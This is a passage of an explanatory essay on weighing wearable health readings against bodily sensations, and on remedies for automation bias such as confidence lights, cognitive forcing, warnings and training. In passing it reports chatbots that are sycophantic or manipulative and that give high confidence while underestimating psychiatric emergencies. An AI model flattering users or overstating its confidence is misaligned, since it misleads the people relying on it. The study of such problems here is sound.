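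An alert from a watch should lead to an ECG before any treatment. *Do We Still Need Conventional Holter ECGs* reports that European and American guidelines require a physician-reviewed ECG for a diagnosis, and that an alert alone should not be the reason to start anticoagulants. These drugs prevent strokes but can cause serious bleeding. The *2025 Japanese Heart Rhythm Society / Japanese Circulation Society Consensus Statement* also warns against diagnosing or treating based on the watch's result alone.

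Some watches can record a simple ECG, which is a useful next step if someone qualified reviews it. In one study described in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Wearable ECG Devices for Atrial Fibrillation and ST-Segment Changes*, the Apple Watch could not classify 27.9% of first recordings. After physicians reviewed the traces, only 1.6% remained unclassified. An "inconclusive" result is a reason to record again or ask a doctor, and does not mean the heart rhythm is normal.

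The absence of an alert from the watch is weaker evidence than an alert. *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?* notes that nobody knows how sensitive the alerts are in different populations, because the large studies followed up only people who received one. A man who keeps feeling his heart flutter shouldn't assume nothing is wrong just because his watch hasn't alerted him. He should try to record an ECG while he feels the flutter. If he also has chest pain or faints, he needs emergency care instead.

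### Sleep and readiness to train

For sleep, which source to trust depends on the question. *Light exposure and sleep architecture in real-world settings* compared 528 days of sleep diaries with Fitbit data from the same people. The two agreed closely on when people woke up (0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement) and when they fell asleep (0.84). They agreed less well on how long people slept (0.65), and hardly at all on sleep efficiency (0.10). So either source can show someone whether she goes to bed later at weekends. Sleep efficiency depends on time spent awake in the night, which trackers often miss and people often misremember.

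Someone who wants to know how sleep is affecting her life should probably begin with her own report. Akre, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing self reported and physiological sleep quality from consumer devices*, followed 249 people in a study of depression for 13 weeks. They trained models to detect each of 14 symptoms of depression, using either a sleep questionnaire or sleep data from an iPhone and Apple Watch. The models using the questionnaire detected all 14 symptoms better than chance, while those using device data detected only two, sleeping too much and low interest in sex, and did barely better than chance on both.

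That comparison favoured the questionnaire because the same person reported both the sleep and the symptoms, often on the same day, and a bleak mood could darken both sets of answers. Timed tests are a better check because people don't rate their own performance. In these tests, people who reported more disturbed sleep processed information somewhat more slowly, with correlations of −0.25 and −0.29, while none of the watch's measures was reliably linked to performance. The differences are modest.

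Readiness to train is the clearest case for trusting the body. Researchers have often given athletes questionnaires about mood, stress and recovery alongside objective measures such as blood markers, heart rate and performance tests. In 56 such studies published up to 2014, the two kinds of measure generally did not correlate. The questionnaires tracked changes in training more sensitively and consistently in 22 of 54 studies, and the objective measures did better much less often.

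One weakness of this evidence is that athletes know how hard they have been training, so someone who has just finished a hard week may report fatigue partly because she expects to be tired. The athletes also filled out established questionnaires, some with dozens of items, so the results may not extend to tapping a smiling or frowning face in an app. But the objective measures were also supposed to reveal the effects of training, and most barely responded to short-term changes in it.

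*Integrative Proposals of Sports Monitoring* suggests that self-report does well because a feeling of readiness combines information from muscles, mood, stress, health and surroundings, whereas a sensor measures one thing precisely. Heart rate variability, for example, gives little information about sore muscles or depleted energy stores. Schaffarczyk and Sperlich (2026) write in *Heart rate variability–guided endurance training* that it can also rise both when an athlete is adapting well and when she is doing too much.

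If heart rate variability is a good guide to readiness, people who train by it should improve more than people who follow a fixed plan. Schaffarczyk and Sperlich describe two reviews from 2021, each of which pooled eight controlled studies. Guided training had no significant advantage over a fixed plan in maximum oxygen uptake or endurance performance. One review found a small benefit for the intensity people could sustain before fatigue built up quickly, but unpublished negative results may mean this benefit is overstated. Some individual studies also suggested that fewer people responded badly to guided training. That would be useful, but it doesn't support overruling a runner who feels fresh.

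Outside sport too, people's daily feelings often don't match their heart rate variability. In *Disconnection Between Self-Reported Wellbeing and Heart Rate Variability from Wearables*, Ungaro, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) gave 39 people a WHOOP band for three months. Average variability was almost the same on days when they felt stressed (63.5 milliseconds) and days when they didn't (63.1). It was slightly lower on days when they felt energised and slightly higher when they felt recovered. The largest gap was for alcohol (54.5 milliseconds with it, 66.2 without).

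PepsiCo funded the study and employs its researchers. The simple analysis pooled all the days together, so a difference between drinkers and non-drinkers could look like an effect of drinking. Participants could also answer only "true" or "false", a limitation that a smaller study cited by Ungaro and colleagues didn't have. The smaller study collected 424 observations over 14 days with a chest strap, and linked higher heart rate variability to less fatigue, less stress and better sleep. Heart rate variability therefore probably carries some information about how people feel, but not enough for a score based on it to settle a disagreement between the device and the person wearing it.

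Self-report also has weaknesses. *Mobile Health (mHealth) Apps in Sport Training* reports that players' wellness ratings did not meaningfully predict their match performance in elite women's football. *Monitoring Training Effects in Athletes* warns that athletes may hide fatigue if they think they will lose their place in the team by admitting it. The runner has no coach to impress, but she may want to train so much that she deceives herself.

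On the morning her watch gave her a readiness score of 58, she felt rested. One reading shouldn't decide whether she is ready to train, and *Nutritional Strategies for Recovery–Adaptation Coupling After Exercise* recommends looking for a change that persists or agrees with other signs. A wrong choice would do little harm, since she would either miss one hard session or have one bad one. She could start with ten easy minutes at a familiar pace. If her heart rate and effort are normal for that pace, she can carry on, and if both are unusually high, she can go home. A fever or aching limbs should keep her at home even if the score is 95.

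### Fetal heart monitors at home

A device can also do harm when its reading is correct. Handheld fetal Dopplers, which cost from under ten pounds to several hundred, let a pregnant woman use ultrasound to listen for her baby's heartbeat at home.

*A qualitative study exploring patient and healthcare practitioner perspectives* (Keating, Mackay and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases published in the *BMJ* in 2009. Both women noticed their babies moving less, felt reassured after using a Doppler, and delayed seeking care. One pregnancy ended in stillbirth. An untrained user can mistake her own pulse, or blood flowing through the placenta, for the baby's heart. One woman interviewed for the study still didn't know whether she had been hearing her daughter or the placenta.

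Even a correctly identified heartbeat doesn't show that the baby is well, because a baby short of oxygen still has one. *Country of birth, educational level and other predictors of seeking care* found that roughly 25% of women seeking care for reduced movements later had a bad outcome, such as a small baby, a baby in poor condition at birth or a stillbirth. Suppose, then, that there is a 25% chance that something is wrong when a woman reports reduced movements. If users would hear a heartbeat in 98% of healthy pregnancies and 90% of troubled ones (both invented figures), hearing it lowers the chance only to 23%. That is still far above the threshold for seeking care, which is about 0.1% if missing a baby in danger is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary visit.

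The mother's own perception is the better early warning. The same paper reports that up to half of women who had a stillbirth noticed movements decrease several days before the baby died, and that most waited more than 24 hours without feeling any movement before contacting anyone.

Seeking care sooner when a baby moves less may save lives. *Implementation of uniform information on fetal movement in a Norwegian population* compared births at 14 hospitals before and after they began giving all women the same information about fetal movements. Among first-time mothers who reported reduced movements, the odds of having waited 48 hours or more fell by 39%, and the odds of stillbirth fell by 64%. Visits for reduced movements did not detectably rise. However, other aspects of care may have improved over the period, and stillbirth rates did not change among women of non-Western origin, smokers or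 women over 34. The result also does not show that women should formally count kicks. *Fetal movement counting is associated with the reduction of delayed maternal reaction* notes that a review of randomised trials found too little evidence that counting prevents stillbirths.

Many of the women interviewed used a Doppler earlier in pregnancy, before they could feel movements, and said it would never replace urgent care. This use is less likely to delay care, though several found that searching for the heartbeat made them more anxious. The danger comes later in pregnancy, when a woman notices a warning sign in her body and uses the device to dismiss it.

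### Why a third check often beats choosing a side

When a device and a person disagree, the obvious course is to follow whichever is usually more accurate. In the earlier example, the device was right nine times in ten and the wearer six times in ten. Following the device when they disagree gives the right answer 86% of the time.

Suppose a third check is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent of the device's and the wearer's. When the device and the wearer disagree, following the check cuts the error rate from 14% to 5%. The check is worth doing if a mistake would be more than about 11 times as bad as the expense and trouble of the check. An ECG for a possible heart problem easily meets that threshold, but a laboratory sleep study to settle one bad sleep score doesn't.

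The check is worth doing only if it is accurate enough to change the decision to trust the device. If it were right only 80% of the time, the device would still be more likely to be right than the wearer, by three to two, even when the check supported the wearer.

When checking a device, a second measurement's independence from the first matters as much as its accuracy. A second oximeter reading helps if the first finger was cold, but not if skin tone shifts every reading in the same direction. A chatbot's interpretation of a watch's data will reflect the watch's errors. A finger-prick test, an ECG or an arm cuff is a more useful check because it measures in a different way from the device.

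A third check is the wrong choice when waiting for it is dangerous. Someone with crushing chest pain or severe breathlessness should call for help first and let the ambulance crew take measurements.

| Quantity | Better source | Main failure | What to do on conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | A validated upper-arm cuff | Taking medication by how one feels, or trusting a watch that shows nearly everyone an average value | Repeat with the cuff over several days, and change no dose without a doctor |
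| Glucose | A blood test, with the sensor for continuous warning and symptoms as a second alarm | Lows that the person cannot feel, and sensor readings that lag behind the blood | Do a finger-prick test, or take sugar first if a low is possible and testing must wait |
| Blood oxygen | An oximeter for detecting low oxygen, the body for judging how ill one is | Falsely normal readings, especially on darker skin | Repeat a low reading and compare it with the usual value, but get help for severe breathlessness whatever it shows |
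| Heart rhythm | An ECG, with the watch alert as a prompt to get one | False alerts where the condition is rare, and missed episodes | Record an ECG, during symptoms if possible, and have a doctor review it |
| Sleep | Either source for timing, one's own report for how restored one feels | Wakefulness that the tracker counts as sleep | Ignore a single night and look at several weeks |
| Readiness to train | One's own report | Scores that miss soreness and stress, and athletes who hide fatigue | Warm up at a familiar pace, then decide |
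| A baby's wellbeing late in pregnancy | The mother's sense of its movements, followed by a professional examination | A heartbeat mistaken for proof that all is well | Contact the maternity unit at once and leave the Doppler in the drawer |

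## Training, design and rules that keep reliance in proportion

People may know that a blood pressure cuff is a better guide than a headache, or that feeling rested is a better guide than a readiness score, but this helps only if they stop to ask which to trust. Most remedies for automation bias are meant to make people stop and ask, while others are meant to improve their judgement when they do. In most of the experiments on these remedies, participants judged patients, meals or machines rather than their own bodies.

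### A traffic light beside the advice

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one remedy on doctors. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

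A randomly chosen group of the physicians also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, which was meant to keep their expectations realistic. The second was a red, orange or green light rating the particular recommendation. According to Lahore University of Management Sciences' registry entry for the trial, the colour depends on the average of confidence ratings for the recommendation from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it is 100%, and orange if it is in between.

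If ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85%, ratings of 60, 70 and 100 give a red light because they average 77. Ratings of 80, 80 and 100 average 87 and give an orange light, even though two of the three models' ratings are below 85.

The physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is a useful gain, given that planted errors had lowered physicians' scores by about 11.6 points in the first trial by Qazi and colleagues. However, the two trials used different models, and the interval includes quite small effects. The physicians saw both cues together, so we can't tell from this trial which one helped.

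The light is also a machine's output, so a doctor who rejects a recommendation because the light is red is trusting a panel of three models instead of one. That is sensible if the panel is more accurate, but the second opinion may not have made her any less inclined to defer to machines.

The panel also had an advantage it would lack in a clinic, because GPT-5.1 had not made the planted errors itself and so had a fair chance of spotting them. In ordinary use, the model that made a mistake would also be one of the three rating it, and the other two might get the same thing wrong. A harder test would use the model's own mistakes, including some that the light marks as orange or green.

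### Deciding before seeing the answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes a person think when making a decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and replaced it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

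In the simple designs, the AI's suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, people had to either decide first and then revise if they wished, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The table shows the share of answers that named the right ingredient to remove. The last row is calculated from the other two.

| Questions | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Forcing designs |
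|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, though people with no AI still did much better on those questions. It did not detectably improve overall accuracy. Based on the last row, this may be because people who stopped to think also rejected some good suggestions.

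That five-point loss could be due to chance. If it is real, forcing raises accuracy by 19 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 5 when the AI is right, so it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. If the AI were wrong 5% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy by about 4 points. Forcing could still be worth using in that case if following wrong advice did more than five times as much harm as rejecting good advice.

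The three forcing designs did not differ detectably, so the experiment doesn't show that committing to an answer is better than waiting half a minute. But committing to an answer leaves a record. The runner could write down whether she feels ready before opening her app, then do ten easy minutes whatever the score. Suppose her feeling and the score disagree on 20 mornings, and her pace and heart rate in the warm-up support her feeling on 15 of them. If the two were equally good, her feeling would be right on 15 or more of those mornings only about 2% of the time. That would give her a reason to trust herself based on her own mornings rather than other people's averages.

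People found the forcing designs more complex than the simple ones, and the more they liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. The results are less clear than Buçinca and colleagues' conclusion that forcing mainly benefits people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, these people's rate of getting both the ingredient and its replacement right rose from 2% to 11% with forcing, while other people's rose from 3% to 6%. But the two groups improved by similar amounts at identifying the ingredient alone, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%.

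Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbot design, cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would be violent. The kind of thinking a prompt encourages may matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for a writing task. Asking them to find the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the task more mentally demanding. Asking them what would happen if a step changed was less effective, and combining the prompts brought no clear benefit.

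Yet people thought the "what if" question was more helpful. In an earlier experiment without AI, O'Sullivan and Schofield found that a debiasing exercise did not improve physicians' diagnoses, although the physicians believed it worked (*A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, 2019). A company that chose its safeguards by user ratings could easily choose the wrong ones.

Looking for assumptions seems well suited to health chatbots, though Ghosh and colleagues tested it only on writing. The man with asthma could ask what the chatbot's advice assumes about him. If it assumes that his inhaler is working, he would realize he forgot to mention that it isn't.

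### Explanations and confidence ratings

Explanations meant to help people catch a machine's mistakes can make them more likely to accept wrong advice. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people often take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence instead of evaluating what it says. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with a total of 731 people found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone.

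Explanations in health apps are useful when users can check them. If a chatbot's claim that a patient's cholesterol has risen comes with references to two dated results in her records, she can check it in seconds. But if an app attributes her low sleep score to too little deep sleep, she has nothing to check that against. The explanation makes the score seem better founded but doesn't help her find an error.

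Showing the machine's uncertainty has a similar weakness. In one of the meal experiment's simple designs, the AI displayed its confidence whenever it was unsure, and people did no better than with the explanation alone. A confidence rating can help only if it tends to be lower when the machine is wrong. The chatbots that judged psychiatric urgency gave high confidence ratings even when they underestimated an emergency, so displaying those ratings would have made matters worse.

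### Does it help to warn people?

The easiest remedy is to tell people that the machine makes mistakes and that they may rely on it too much, though critics doubt that this helps. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and the banner warning people about a sycophantic chatbot did not reduce the chatbot's influence on them.

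Warning people about automation bias can reduce errors, but it doesn't prevent them all. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in hiring, describes a flight simulation in which people who learned about automation bias and were told to verify the system performed better than a control group. The instruction to verify may have mattered more than the warning.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments that tested warnings directly. Participants classified pictures of tissue by whether they showed more dark or light cells. For 60 pictures, they saw recommendations from a supposed AI. It was right about 50 and wrong about all ten pictures of one type, in which the numbers of dark and light cells were close. The table shows how often people misclassified those ten. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups.

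| Experiment | What people read about the AI | Errors on the ten pictures |
|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing about its accuracy | 29% |
| First | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% |
| First | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% |
| Second | No warning | about 30% |
| Second | It can be biased and make mistakes | about 17% |
| Third | No warning | 35% |
| Third | It can be biased and make mistakes | 32% |
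| Third | The same warning, but no recommendations to follow | 4% |

The first two experiments look encouraging, but the benefit nearly disappeared when the third repeated the second with 243 people. Averaged over the second and third experiments, the general warning reduced errors by about eight percentage points. That is a useful reduction from two sentences of text, but in the third experiment, people who had the AI and were warned still made eight times as many errors as people without the AI.

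The paper also credits the warning with protecting people after the AI was gone, but its third experiment did not show this, because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly. After the AI was removed, participants classified more pictures alone. The error rate on the difficult type was 6% for people who had never had the AI's recommendations, 15% for those who had used the AI with a warning, and 24% for those who had used it without one. Only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the people who had never had the AI.

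In the first experiment, people who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated that 22% of its recommendations were wrong. This was closer to the true figure of 17% than either informed group's estimate, yet these people made the most errors. Knowing how often a machine is wrong doesn't tell people which answers to doubt. The result suggests that warnings lack this information, which the traffic light is meant to provide.

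Warnings can also make people reject good advice. The same paper cites a study in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

### Practising with a machine that fails

People seem to learn more from experiencing a failure than from hearing that one might occur. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained engineering students on the simulated life-support system that Manzey later used to study how people miss a wrong diagnosis. They told every student that the automated aid could fail and to cross-check it. For about half of the students, the aid failed to announce two of the ten faults in training.

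In the test that followed, the aid correctly announced nine faults but failed to announce the tenth. That fault was missed by 80% of the students who had only heard the warning and 18% of those who had practised with failures. When the aid failed to announce another fault soon afterwards, 22% of the first group and 18% of the second missed it. The first group seems to have learned more from one real failure than from the warning, although with 23 students in all, each percentage represents only a few people.

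The aid gave a wrong diagnosis for the last fault, and 74% of the students followed it. Those who had practised with missed alarms did no better than the others. They had learned to watch for faults that the aid did not announce, but not to question its diagnoses. In an earlier study described by Bahner and colleagues, students who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more closely between alarms.

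Training therefore has to include the kind of failure people will encounter. A runner whose watch once failed to record a workout may go on trusting its sleep scores. She could learn more by reading in bed for an hour, keeping still, and seeing whether the watch counts the hour as sleep. This could show her firsthand that the watch mistakes stillness for sleep, though it may or may not change how she uses the score.

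The students trained on a single system for two four-hour sessions, and few people would spend that long learning to use a watch. Employers can require such training, as airlines do, but its effects may fade.

### Guessing first, then measuring

Blood glucose awareness training teaches people with diabetes to read their own bodies, whereas the remedies above deal with how people treat the machine. They estimate their glucose from how they feel, then measure it to see how far off they were. *The role of structured education in the management of hypoglycaemia* describes an eight-week programme that teaches them to notice difficulty thinking and physical changes, such as changes in how well they move. The programme covers both high and low glucose.

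In this method, the person commits to a judgement and then gets an accurate answer while they still remember the sensation. A student pilot gets similar feedback when they lift the goggles and see that the aircraft is banking.

*A parallel randomised controlled trial of the Hypoglycaemia Awareness Restoration Programme* compares two programmes for people with type 1 diabetes who kept having severe lows, which require someone else's help. Among those who took glucose awareness training, the median fell from five severe lows in the year before the trial to one in the first year and none in the second. The newer Hypoglycaemia Awareness Restoration Programme had similar results.

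Those improvements are large, but the trial compared two programmes with each other, not with ordinary care. People who join a trial after an unusually bad year tend to have a better one next anyway. The figures also count severe lows rather than accurate guesses, and people can reduce lows by adjusting their insulin better or eating sooner. *Current and future therapies to treat impaired awareness of hypoglycemia* notes that some general diabetes courses also improved awareness, though they were not designed to. Paying attention to bodily cues may therefore be only part of what works.

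In *HypoAware*, Rondags, de Wit and colleagues (2015) describe the training as effective but so demanding that it is hard to put into practice. They designed a shorter, partly online programme based on it.

Weller and colleagues propose applying the first half of this method to wearables. Most apps open with a score, a colour and some advice. The proposed app would instead begin with a short body scan and invite users to record how they feel, in writing or aloud. Users would then choose whether to look at the data, and an AI model could ask them about any mismatch between the data and what they recorded. The design is meant to limit somatic offloading by making people consult their sensations every time. There are no outcome data for the proposal.

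Asking people how they slept before they see the score would give them an independent judgement to compare with it. But then treating the score as the right answer could do harm. A finger-prick test is accurate enough to learn from, but someone whose watch counts an hour of quiet reading as sleep would learn to make the same mistake. After six months she might predict her score very well without judging her sleep any better, though her growing agreement with the watch would look like progress.

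Guess-and-measure training suits quantities that can be measured well. A runner could practise running a lap of a track in a chosen time without looking at her watch, then check the time. She can also record how rested she feels before checking her watch, but there is no measurement to correct that answer with.

### What the law asks for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of AI systems that the law classes as high-risk, and it mentions automation bias by name. According to the summary in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, the design of such a system must let the overseer understand the system's strengths and limits, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The overseer must also be able to override it.

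A developer might try to meet the awareness requirement with a sentence on the screen. Judging by the three experiments with tissue pictures, that would help a little but be far from enough. The requirements about interpreting and overriding are more demanding, because an overseer can use an override button well only if something helps her tell a wrong output from a right one.

The article is also written for cases where somebody has the job of overseeing the system. In a hospital, that could be a radiologist with the image in front of her. A man reading his own stress score has no such role and often no independent evidence, and the article gives him no protection unless the software in his device is legally classified as high-risk.

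Pressure from a regulator can also produce alerts that people ignore. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes Tesla's recall of two million cars in December 2023, after the US road safety regulator found that Autopilot did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. A software update made the warnings more prominent and suspended the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Tesla provided no training with the update, only a written summary that drivers could skip, and the regulator opened a new investigation four months later. In the first fatal US crash involving Autopilot, in 2016, the driver had ignored several alerts.

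Kahn and colleagues recommend standards for what users must understand before they operate such systems. That is realistic for pilots and soldiers, but hardly for everyone who buys a smart ring or opens a chatbot. Organisations can also hold people responsible for their overall performance or for making accurate decisions, which reduced automation bias in flight simulations cited in *Check the box!* This does not help a wearer, who already bears the consequences of her own decisions.

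For consumer products, requiring evidence might achieve more than requiring warnings. Before selling a health feature, a company could show ordinary users a mix of right and wrong outputs, as experimenters do. It could then publish how many people followed the wrong outputs and how many rejected the right ones, with and without the feature's safeguards.
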